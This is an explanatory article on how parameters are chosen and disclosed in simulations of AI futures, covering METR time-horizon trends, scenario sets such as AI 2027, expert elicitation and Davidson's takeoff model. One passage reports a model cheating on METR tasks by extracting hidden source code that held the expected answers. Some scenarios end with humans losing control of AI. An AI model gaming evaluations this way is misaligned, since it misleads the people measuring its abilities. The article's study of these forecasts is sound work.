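# Choosing and disclosing parameters in simulations of AI futures

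## What a simulation of AI futures is made of

A simulation of AI futures works out how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years from assumptions that somebody can state and change. Researchers, governments and AI companies use such simulations to ask when AI will match human experts, how fast it will improve after that, whether people will stay in control of it and what it will do to the economy. The results usually take the form of dates, probabilities or growth rates. Somebody had to choose the numbers that went in, and the choice can matter a great deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, point out that modest changes to one input of an influential forecasting model can move its predicted date by decades. (Language models drafted most of the review's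 text; the RAND researchers directed and checked it.)

### Four kinds of simulation

In an equation model, a modeller writes formulas for how some quantities affect others, and a computer uses them to calculate how those quantities change over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the AI Futures Model to turn assumptions about AI research into predicted dates for milestones. GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of the wider economy.

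A chain of probabilities is much simpler. The modeler splits a question into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build AI able to do most research by some date, a 50% chance that their methods for controlling it then fail, and a 30% chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe. The probability of all three is 12%. Raising the second estimate to 70% increases the result to about 17%.

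Written scenarios tell a story, usually with dates. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American AI company as its systems automate coding, then research, and within about a year become much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing and nearly everyone dies. In the other, they slow down a little and humanity survives. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, covers a wider range of outcomes in less detail. It has five stories, from a new AI winter to runaway self-improvement, each with two endings.

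In a game, players act as governments or companies, so the future depends partly on their decisions. The organiser still sets the starting position and the rules. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Language models can also act as the players, which makes it cheap to run the same game many times.

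Real projects mix these. AI 2027 came with numerical forecasts of computing power, timelines and takeoff. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, its co-author Eli Lifland said that some of these forecasts connect only loosely to the story. The team finished the computing forecast early and more or less copied it into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly served to explain the team's reasoning.

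### The parts, on a toy model

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a model small enough to check by hand. Take the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that they complete at a stated success rate. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours today and doubles every 6 months, and someone wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. (These figures are inventions that keep the arithmetic easy.) After t months the horizon in hours is

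H(t) = 10 × 2^(t/6)

Going from 10 to 160 takes four doublings, so the answer is 24 months.

The 10 hours is the initial condition, the quantity's value at the start of the simulation. The 6-month doubling time is a parameter, an assumed number that the model's maker or user can change. The 160-hour milestone is also a parameter, though people tend to overlook it because it looks like part of the question. The functional form is the shape of the equation, here exponential growth. The 24 months is the output.

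Changing a model's functional form is different from changing a parameter. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same four doublings would take 6 + 5.4 + 4.9 + 4.4 months, a bit under 21 in total. The first doubling would still take 6 months, so a user who looked only at that number would see no difference between the two models.

Now for the different things people mean by "the value" of a parameter. A point estimate is a single best guess, say 6 months for the doubling time. A parameter range covers everything the maker finds plausible, perhaps 4 to 8 months, which gives results from 16 to 32 months. The default is whatever sits in the box when a user opens the model, and it need not be the maker's best guess. A maker who has since come round to 5 months may have left the default at 6, and then most visitors will read off 24 months where she would answer 20. A preset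 is a named bundle of values that a user loads all at once:

| Preset | Horizon today | Doubling time | Milestone | Time to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central (the default) | 10 hours | 6 months | 160 hours | 24 months |
| Fast | 10 hours | 4 months | 160 hours | 16 months |
| Slow | 10 hours | 8 months | 640 hours | 48 months |

The name "Slow" is a little misleading, because a user would take it to mean that the whole delay comes from slower progress. Stretching the doubling time to 8 months adds 8 months to the central result, while moving the milestone to 640 hours, with the doubling time unchanged, adds 12. More of the delay therefore comes from the harder milestone.

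Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry ranges through to the output. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain parameter from its range, runs the model, records the result and repeats, often thousands of times. If it draws the doubling time evenly from between 4 and 8 months, the median result of the toy model is 24 months, and half the runs reach the milestone within two years. If the milestone also varies, at 160 hours in half the runs and 640 in the rest, the median rises to about 29 months and the share of runs that reach it within two years falls from 50% to 25%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A Monte Carlo probability is the share of draws in which something happened, so it depends on the ranges and on whether the parameters vary independently, as they do in this example.

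### Parameters without equations

A story has parameters as well. The Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios along two axes. The first is the speed of progress. Either AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. The second is the concentration of development, meaning whether one dominant actor holds the most advanced AI or several compete. Choosing a position on each axis sets a parameter, though less exactly than entering a number does. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the scenarios, describes the axes as "not precisely defined" and each scenario's position as approximate.

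The Centre for Future Generations chose the nine parameters behind those axes from 25 candidates and treated each as a yes-or-no question. The questions included whether AI agents speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether a method exists that reliably gives AI its developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge its work, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

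The team discarded some combinations because of judgements that readers might dispute. It ruled out an escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a top security matter without that automation. This judgement alone removes a quarter of the 512 combinations.

The scenarios also contain numerical settings. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, where progress stalls; 3-fold in Big AI, where a few companies dominate; 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race; and 3.5-fold in Take-off, where AI improves itself. Each scenario also has its own factor, from 0.7 to 0.9, that slows this growth over time. Diplomacy and Arms Race have nearly the same speed settings, so they differ mainly in whether states cooperate.

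Numbers in a story are easy to lose track of. In the narrative of Take-off, training compute grows more than 5-fold a year, but the method notes give 3.5-fold. After five years, before any slowdown, the higher rate gives nearly six times as much compute as the lower one, and a reader cannot tell which rate applies in the story. In an equation model, the program would have used one of the two rates.

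Parameters in a written scenario are also hard to change. A user of the toy model can try a new doubling time in a second. Lifland told AXRP that adjusting the computing figures in AI 2027 was fairly easy, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. So the team made few such changes. By the time of publication, the lead author's median date had moved later, but the team left the story's year unchanged.

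### Takeoff, alignment and diffusion

Nearly all of these simulations depend heavily on assumptions about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and economic diffusion. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one stated capability milestone to a much higher one, for instance from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Economic diffusion is how AI, once technically available, spreads into use across firms and affects output. People often conflate the three, using "fast AI" to mean a future that is sudden, dangerous and economically explosive.

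Takeoff and diffusion can happen at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues call them "related but distinct" and describe both mixed cases. In the first, capabilities leap ahead inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes, which worries some people because outsiders would see little of it. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may then both be right. In the second, capabilities improve gradually but firms adopt each improvement immediately, so the economy changes a great deal without any leap in capabilities.

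In the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), Slow Burn and Open Frontier share one capability trajectory, in which AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Slow Burn combines it with limited adoption and minimal economic uplift, while Open Frontier has significant adoption and many more job losses. Since its previous set of scenarios, the office has also separated labour displacement from diffusion and given it its own scale, because how widely firms use AI is a different question from how that use affects jobs.

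A scenario's alignment outcome can vary while its speed stays the same. Take-off, the fastest of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, ends either in broad prosperity or in humans losing control, and the two endings have identical scores for the automation of AI research from 2029 onward. In AI 2027, the better ending depends on alignment being easy enough to solve with a few months' delay. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending for a world where two or three months would not be enough, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. Alignment difficulty is therefore a parameter of AI 2027, even though no number for it appears in the story.

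The three may still be related in fact. The Centre for Future Generations left a sudden takeoff out of its nine core parameters because it saw it mainly as a cause of misalignment. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the economy will keep pace with capabilities, while those who expect a rapid one argue that the two could separate. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws takeoff speed and diffusion independently assumes there is no such link. Definitions can also link the two. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This makes diffusion part of what "takeoff" means, so a model that uses his definition cannot set the two separately.

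### Forecasting, exploring, recommending

The justification a parameter value needs depends on what the simulation is for. In the toy model, someone who uses a doubling time of 4 months to forecast has to show that it is likely, for example with measurements or a record of earlier predictions that came true. Someone who uses it to explore only has to show that it is possible and would change plans. Someone who uses it to recommend also has to consider the harm of being wrong. A ministry that thinks 6 months is the most likely value may still plan around 4, because late safeguards do more harm than early ones. That can be a good reason to use 4 months, but it depends on how the ministry weighs the two errors, and it doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect the milestone in 16 months.

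Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way. They add that two people who accept the same forecast may still make different decisions because, for example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against innovation differently.

AI 2027 is mostly a forecast. Its authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the big points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They also had to pick details, such as the goals the AI ends up with, which Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The scenarios from the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations are exploratory, and neither organisation attaches probabilities to them. The Government Office for Science also leaves out any response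 by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against its scenarios. This omission would be odd in a forecast, since governments do respond.

One of the Centre for Future Generations' choices shows the difference most clearly. It dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, by its own account "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. (Its shorthand for the excluded combination describes the guardrails against misuse as failing, which looks like a slip, since that is the case it kept.) This is a fair reason in an exploration, but it means that the number of scenarios in which open models lead to disaster is not evidence that they usually would.

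## Where parameter ranges come from

Whoever set the toy model's doubling time at 6 months might have measured it, inferred it from the pace of an earlier technology, asked experts, used her own judgement or copied it from another model. Or she might have started from a date she already believed and worked out which doubling time would produce it. A value's origin, or provenance, matters because each origin supports different claims and is prone to different errors. Few parameters have only one origin; a measured growth rate, for example, always involves a judgement about which years to measure.

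### Measured trends

The best-known measured parameter in this field comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them against the clock. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every system, METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

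Here p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates, and the slope of the line through them gives the doubling time.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published doubling times from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. They depend heavily on the year in which the line starts:

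| Data since | Doubling time | Ten doublings | Counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 5.4 years | mid-2031 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 years | autumn 2029 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 years | mid-2028 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Ten doublings would increase that about a thousandfold, to roughly six years of full-time work. A modeller who sets her milestone at six years of work can use the same set of measurements to get dates that differ by three years.

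All three rows are defensible. The longest series covers the most history, though METR had to reuse estimates from its previous suite for the oldest models. The shortest is closest to the present pace but relies on few models. For the data since 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two rows' estimates of 89 and 196 days. A modeller who uses that interval as her parameter range therefore rules out both, possibly without noticing.

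The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the doubling time fell to 131 days because estimates for old models dropped (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) while those for recent models rose (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the new suite is better, but also that it tracks a slightly different trend.

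In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting this cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is only about a third of one doubling. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so by rough arithmetic the correction makes the doubling time perhaps 5% longer.

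The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the doubling time. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results, because the curve no longer had to stay flat to accommodate a few failures at easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the same pattern. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time might also change if more skilled people had tended to get the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether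 they had.

The worst case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The choice of scoring rule alone changes the result by over four and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

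A model that uses these data takes two parameters from them, the starting horizon and the doubling time, which differ greatly in quality. The starting horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more, which shifts the milestone date by a little over one doubling time. The doubling time is fairly stable for a given set of years, but any error in it adds up with each doubling before the milestone.

### How far a measured trend reaches

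A measured trend is good evidence about performance on the same tasks in the near future. Simulations usually need broader evidence, because their milestones are far beyond the tasks in the suite and often involve a different kind of work.

Even within METR's task suite, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult the tasks are for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, some of the fast growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, came from a range where difficulty barely rose, and a doubling time fitted across that range is a doubtful guide to later growth.

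Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and its human sample exceedingly small and biased. METR concedes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people it times know less about the task than an employee would, so its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. It adds that the task suite is too short to give reliable readings above 16 hours. One of the main contributors to the original measurements, writing for METR (2026), complained that many readers overstate the measurements' precision.

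Performance on real work provides a check on time horizons measured with benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026. That puts their 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, although METR had already measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for serving models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark trend badly overstates both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

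The argument about the present level is strong, but the argument about speed seems weaker, at least on OpenAI's headline figures. In March the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon on real tasks more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. His finding is compatible with the headline figures, and a modeller who cares about reliable automation should probably give it more weight. The figures are also one company's estimates of its own work.

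Trends can change pace, too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at that company. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A line fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted about half the progress that followed. Outsiders can't fully check the explanation for the faster growth, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

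METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A simulation that applies the coding trend to all AI research assumes that models will catch up on tasks that need judgement by the dates the trend implies.

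### When measurements disagree: algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability. If progress is threefold, a system that took 300 units of compute last year takes 100 this year. Many equation models multiply this factor by the growth in computing power, so errors in the factor compound.

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls vary widely. One is about 3x a year, another is about 6x with an interval from 1x (no progress) to 50x, and a third runs from 16x to 60x. After three years, the same ability would need 27 times less compute at 3x a year, about 200 times less at 6x, and between 4,000 and 216,000 times less at 16x to 60x.

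Analysts infer the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing systems that different developers trained in different years. They estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the remainder to better algorithms. That remainder can easily include the effects of better data or an undercount of someone's compute. Leading developers have also increased their compute almost every year, which makes it hard to tell the effect of more compute from the effect of time.

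Published rates also differ in what they measure. The compute needed to match an ability another developer already has may fall much faster than the compute needed to reach a new one, because a follower can copy methods or train on the leader's outputs. The follower's rate is the right one for modeling how quickly small companies catch up, but it would make a model of the frontier run far too fast. An average of all the published figures would fit neither use.

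### Analogies and borrowed values

When nobody can measure a quantity, a modeller can use the value measured in a comparable case. For example, earlier technology sectors that grew very fast all levelled off eventually, which is a reason to include a slowdown in a forecast of AI revenue. The comparison gives little guidance on when the slowdown would come, and someone who thinks AI will eventually do every kind of work can object that no earlier sector had so large a market.

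The human brain has served as another comparison. Forecasters estimate how much computation a brain performs and ask when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict 2010 in a 1988 estimate and 2040 in a 1999 one. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain, and reached a median of about 2050. These dates span about 40 years, although all three estimates use the human brain as their reference. An analogy can show that a value is possible or has a precedent, but the choice of comparison, and of which feature to compare, usually determines most of the answer.

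Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, used Cotra's method to set the compute that AGI would require. Borrowing saves work and makes models easier to compare. But if all three models give similar dates, that is much weaker evidence than three separate estimates would be, because an error in the shared compute requirement would shift all three dates. Borrowed values can also become outdated. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for AGI, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updated values move the model's date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone who copied the old settings could not tell from the numbers alone that they were outdated.

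### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting a parameter's value from people who know the subject. A careful organiser asks each expert for three quantiles: a low value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, and a median. Asking for the extremes first helps, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay close to it. The organiser then fits a probability distribution to the three values, and the Monte Carlo simulation draws from that distribution.

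A modeler can also ask experts questions whose answers she already knows. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time, she widens the expert's other ranges or gives them less weight. Practitioners call these calibration questions, a different sense of the word from calibrating a model to a target. They are hard to write for AI futures. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to the 2040s.

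The organiser also has to choose how to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the doubling time at 4 to 6 months and another at 10 to 14. If she averages their low values and their high values, she gets 7 to 10 months, a range that both experts consider unlikely. If she instead gives each expert half of the random draws, the disagreement stays visible. The middle 80% of results then runs from a little over 4 months to a little over 13, with few draws between the two experts' ranges. Averaging is fine when the experts broadly agree and differ only by noise, but it handles a real dispute badly.

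The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about two milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so a 69-year gap is hard to believe, and a modeller who wants "the expert date" has to pick one. Answers about the same milestone also differed depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects of this kind at 10 to 15 years.

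In the year after the 2022 survey, the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Estimates that shift this much so quickly are evidence of what researchers thought at the time, but they give little reason to treat either date as a stable property of the technology.

### Judgement, and working backwards

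The AI Futures Model bases only some of its parameters on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. One of these guesses is the time horizon an AI system would need to do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone the model calls an Automated Coder. That time horizon can't be measured because no such system exists.

In April, the project's head, Kokotajlo (2026), reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland changed his to 4.5. Together with new data, these changes moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

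The new doubling time is based on measurements, so a reader can dispute it by citing METR's table. The one-year requirement is harder to dispute because the stated reason for it is an impression of a model. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. The guess may still be reasonable, and Kokotajlo published the old value, the new value and his reason for the change, so readers who are less impressed by the model can work out how much of the shift in the date they accept.

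Judgements also lag behind the evidence. The project issued another update in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but thought that many of the forecasters then shortening their timelines were correcting an earlier failure to update. A default based on judgement therefore needs a date next to it.

Calibration works backwards from a result to the parameter that produces it. For the toy model to go from 10 hours to 160 in 24 months, each of its four doublings must take 6 months. This is legitimate when the target is an observation. For example, a modeller can start her model in 2020 and choose a parameter value that makes it reproduce what had happened by 2025.

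Calibrating a model to a target goes wrong when the target is itself a forecast. If a target of 24 months came from a survey of experts, the model's answer of 24 months repeats the survey and should not be counted as a second opinion. A single target also cannot fix two parameters. Starting from a horizon of 10 hours, a model reaches a 160-hour milestone in 24 months if the horizon doubles every 6 months, and a 640-hour milestone in the same time if it doubles every 4 months. After one year, the first version predicts a horizon of 40 hours and the second predicts 80, so models that agree on the final date can disagree about the progress before it.

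### Why ranges come out too narrow

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, the true value falls outside much more than 10% of the time. Psychologists have observed this repeatedly since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that people start from their best guess and adjust too little, or imagine one scenario and vary only its details.

Statistical ranges can be too narrow for a different reason. A confidence interval covers only the kinds of error its maker allowed for. METR's intervals come from resampling the tasks and the attempts, so they show how much the estimate might change with another set of similar tasks, but not with another scoring rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the normal rule gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes the other two estimates, 71 hours and over 270 hours.

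This problem doesn't always arise. When METR tried a dozen or so ways of drawing the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the results generally stayed within its published intervals, which reached about a factor of two in each direction. METR also warned that noise in the estimated task lengths, which the intervals don't include, could have inflated the best models' horizons by an unknown amount. Its tentative correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

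Fixing a parameter at a single value gives it the narrowest possible range. AI 2027's timelines model held some values fixed, so its Monte Carlo results could not reflect any uncertainty about them. Modellers often fix quantities that seem less interesting than the others, which leaves their uncertainty out of the output without anyone having argued that it is small.

A practical remedy is to build the range from several defensible estimates, then add the statistical error of each. For METR's doubling time, this gives a range of at least 89 to 196 days. The modeller may well think the recent pace is the better guide and weight her draws towards 89 days, but she should have to disclose this.

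### Parameters that move together

Kokotajlo's two revisions also show why the parameters in a Monte Carlo simulation shouldn't always vary independently. He shortened the doubling time and lowered the requirement in the same update, both partly because of Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had been less capable than he expected, he would presumably have kept or raised both values, so his uncertainty about one is linked to his uncertainty about the other.

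Take plain exponential growth (which is not the AI Futures Model) and start from an 80% horizon of 1 hour, with 2,000 working hours in a year. Kokotajlo's old and new values then combine in four ways:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Time to milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 months |
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months |

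If the computer draws the two parameters independently, with even odds for each value, all four results are equally likely, and the chance of reaching the milestone within four years is 25%. If the parameters always move together, only the top and bottom rows can occur, and the chance is 50%. The average is practically the same in both cases. Independent draws let a fast value for one parameter offset a slow value for the other, so extreme outcomes look rarer than they should.

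Independent draws can also overstate uncertainty, even when each parameter has the right range. Suppose the data show that compute and algorithms together improved AI by a factor of 12 a year, but leave open whether compute contributed a factor of 2 and algorithms 6, or the reverse. Independent draws would pair 2 with 2 a quarter of the time and 6 with 6 another quarter, giving combined factors of 4 and 36, which the data rule out.

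The 50% horizon (h) and steepness (β) of METR's curve are linked in this way. Many reasonable changes to the fit lower a recent model's 50% horizon and raise its 80% horizon, because they make the curve steeper. When every task under 15 minutes was counted as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by a quarter while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A simulation that uses both horizons should draw h and β from the same fit and calculate the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Drawing the two horizons separately would produce systems that no version of the curve allows, including some whose 80% horizon is longer than their 50% horizon.

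Most pairs of parameters have no such formula, so the modeller has to estimate the link by judgement. She can ask the experts a conditional question, such as what requirement they would expect if the doubling time were 4 months. She can also sample a common cause first, such as whether chips become scarce, and let the result shift every parameter it affects. Both methods require another guess, but assuming the parameters are independent is also a guess, and often a less plausible one.

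## Setting the speed of takeoff

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so modellers can't set its speed from a measured trend, as they can with a doubling time. Instead, they break takeoff into parts that resemble things people have measured. Tom Davidson started this approach with a model he published in 2023 while working at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and many later models use some version of it.

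### The gap and the speed of crossing it

In Davidson's compute-centric model, an AI system's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computation, the same chips supply three times as much effective compute. Modellers usually count effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

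Takeoff starts when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it can do all of them. Its length is a simple division:

takeoff in years = gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

Davidson gives three settings in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* His median setting is a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, which takes about 3 years. His aggressive setting is a gap of 1 order of magnitude, crossed at 2 a year, which takes half a year. His conservative setting is a gap of 8 orders of magnitude, crossed at 0.5 a year, which takes 16 years.

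The last two settings change both parameters in the same direction. Mixing them gives much less extreme results:

| Gap | Speed 2 a year | Speed 1.3 a year | Speed 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 3.5 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 7 years |
| 8 | 4 years | 6.2 years | 16 years |

Davidson paired a wide gap with slow progress because he found a wide gap most plausible if full automation is very hard to reach. In that case, developers would probably have already bought most of the chips they could by the time takeoff began, and hardware would be closer to its physical limits.

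The width of the gap is mostly a judgement, supported by some analogies. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and training a model three times as large, with more data to match, takes about ten times as much compute. If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20% of human tasks even after training, the gap might be only one order of magnitude wide. But AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, so it could do 20% of them long before it could do the rest. Davidson estimated that language models would solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and he expected the compute required to vary even more across the whole economy. He conceded that the chimpanzee comparison ignores this unevenness, which makes it weak evidence about the gap's width.

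The speed has a better starting point because its baseline rests on measurements. Over the decade before the slides, the effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year, with 0.5 coming from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. For the takeoff itself, Davidson lowered the contribution from spending to 0.3 and doubled the other two, to 0.2 and 0.8, because AI would be helping with the research. Without that doubling, the speed would be 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and the median takeoff would last 4.4 years. The doubling is a guess about how much AI will help its own development, and it shortens the median takeoff by well over a year.

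### How the training requirement changes the speed

A modeller might expect the amount of compute needed for full automation to affect only the date. In Davidson's forecasts it also affected the speed. His median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) with the algorithms of 2020. He also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10³¹, a hundred thousand times lower:

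| Takeoff shorter than | Requirement 10³⁶ | Requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and they depend on which tasks are counted. When Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% and 100% of the tasks in AI research, rather than in the whole economy, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year fell from 25% to 10%. He expected AI to automate AI research early, so that research would already be moving faster by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks.

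The requirement also matters a lot for the date. Two changes to the inputs in 2025 brought Davidson's original date forward:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The faster growth came from Epoch AI's data, which implied that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. Davidson's slides had put recent growth at about tenfold. The lower requirement came from a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Extrapolating from those systems' effective compute, using Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% of tasks, gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

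The 2.5% figure was hard to support with data, and anything from 1% to 10% seemed defensible, but varying it alone across that range moved the date by eight years. An aggressive version of the update started from 10%, narrowed the gap and kept growth at its recent pace. It put full automation in 2026, which now looks plainly wrong, while the conservative version put it in 2035.

### The feedback parameter

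Dividing a gap by a speed works less well once AI does all the research, because each improvement then changes the speed of the next one. Modelers of this stage often ask whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

The speed of takeoff depends on a feedback parameter, usually written r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the one before. But better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so effort accumulates faster.

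Suppose r is 1. The next doubling of software needs twice as much effort as the last one, and the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast, so it takes exactly as long. If r is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times as much effort and takes about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1, which is why the value 1 separates acceleration from fading.

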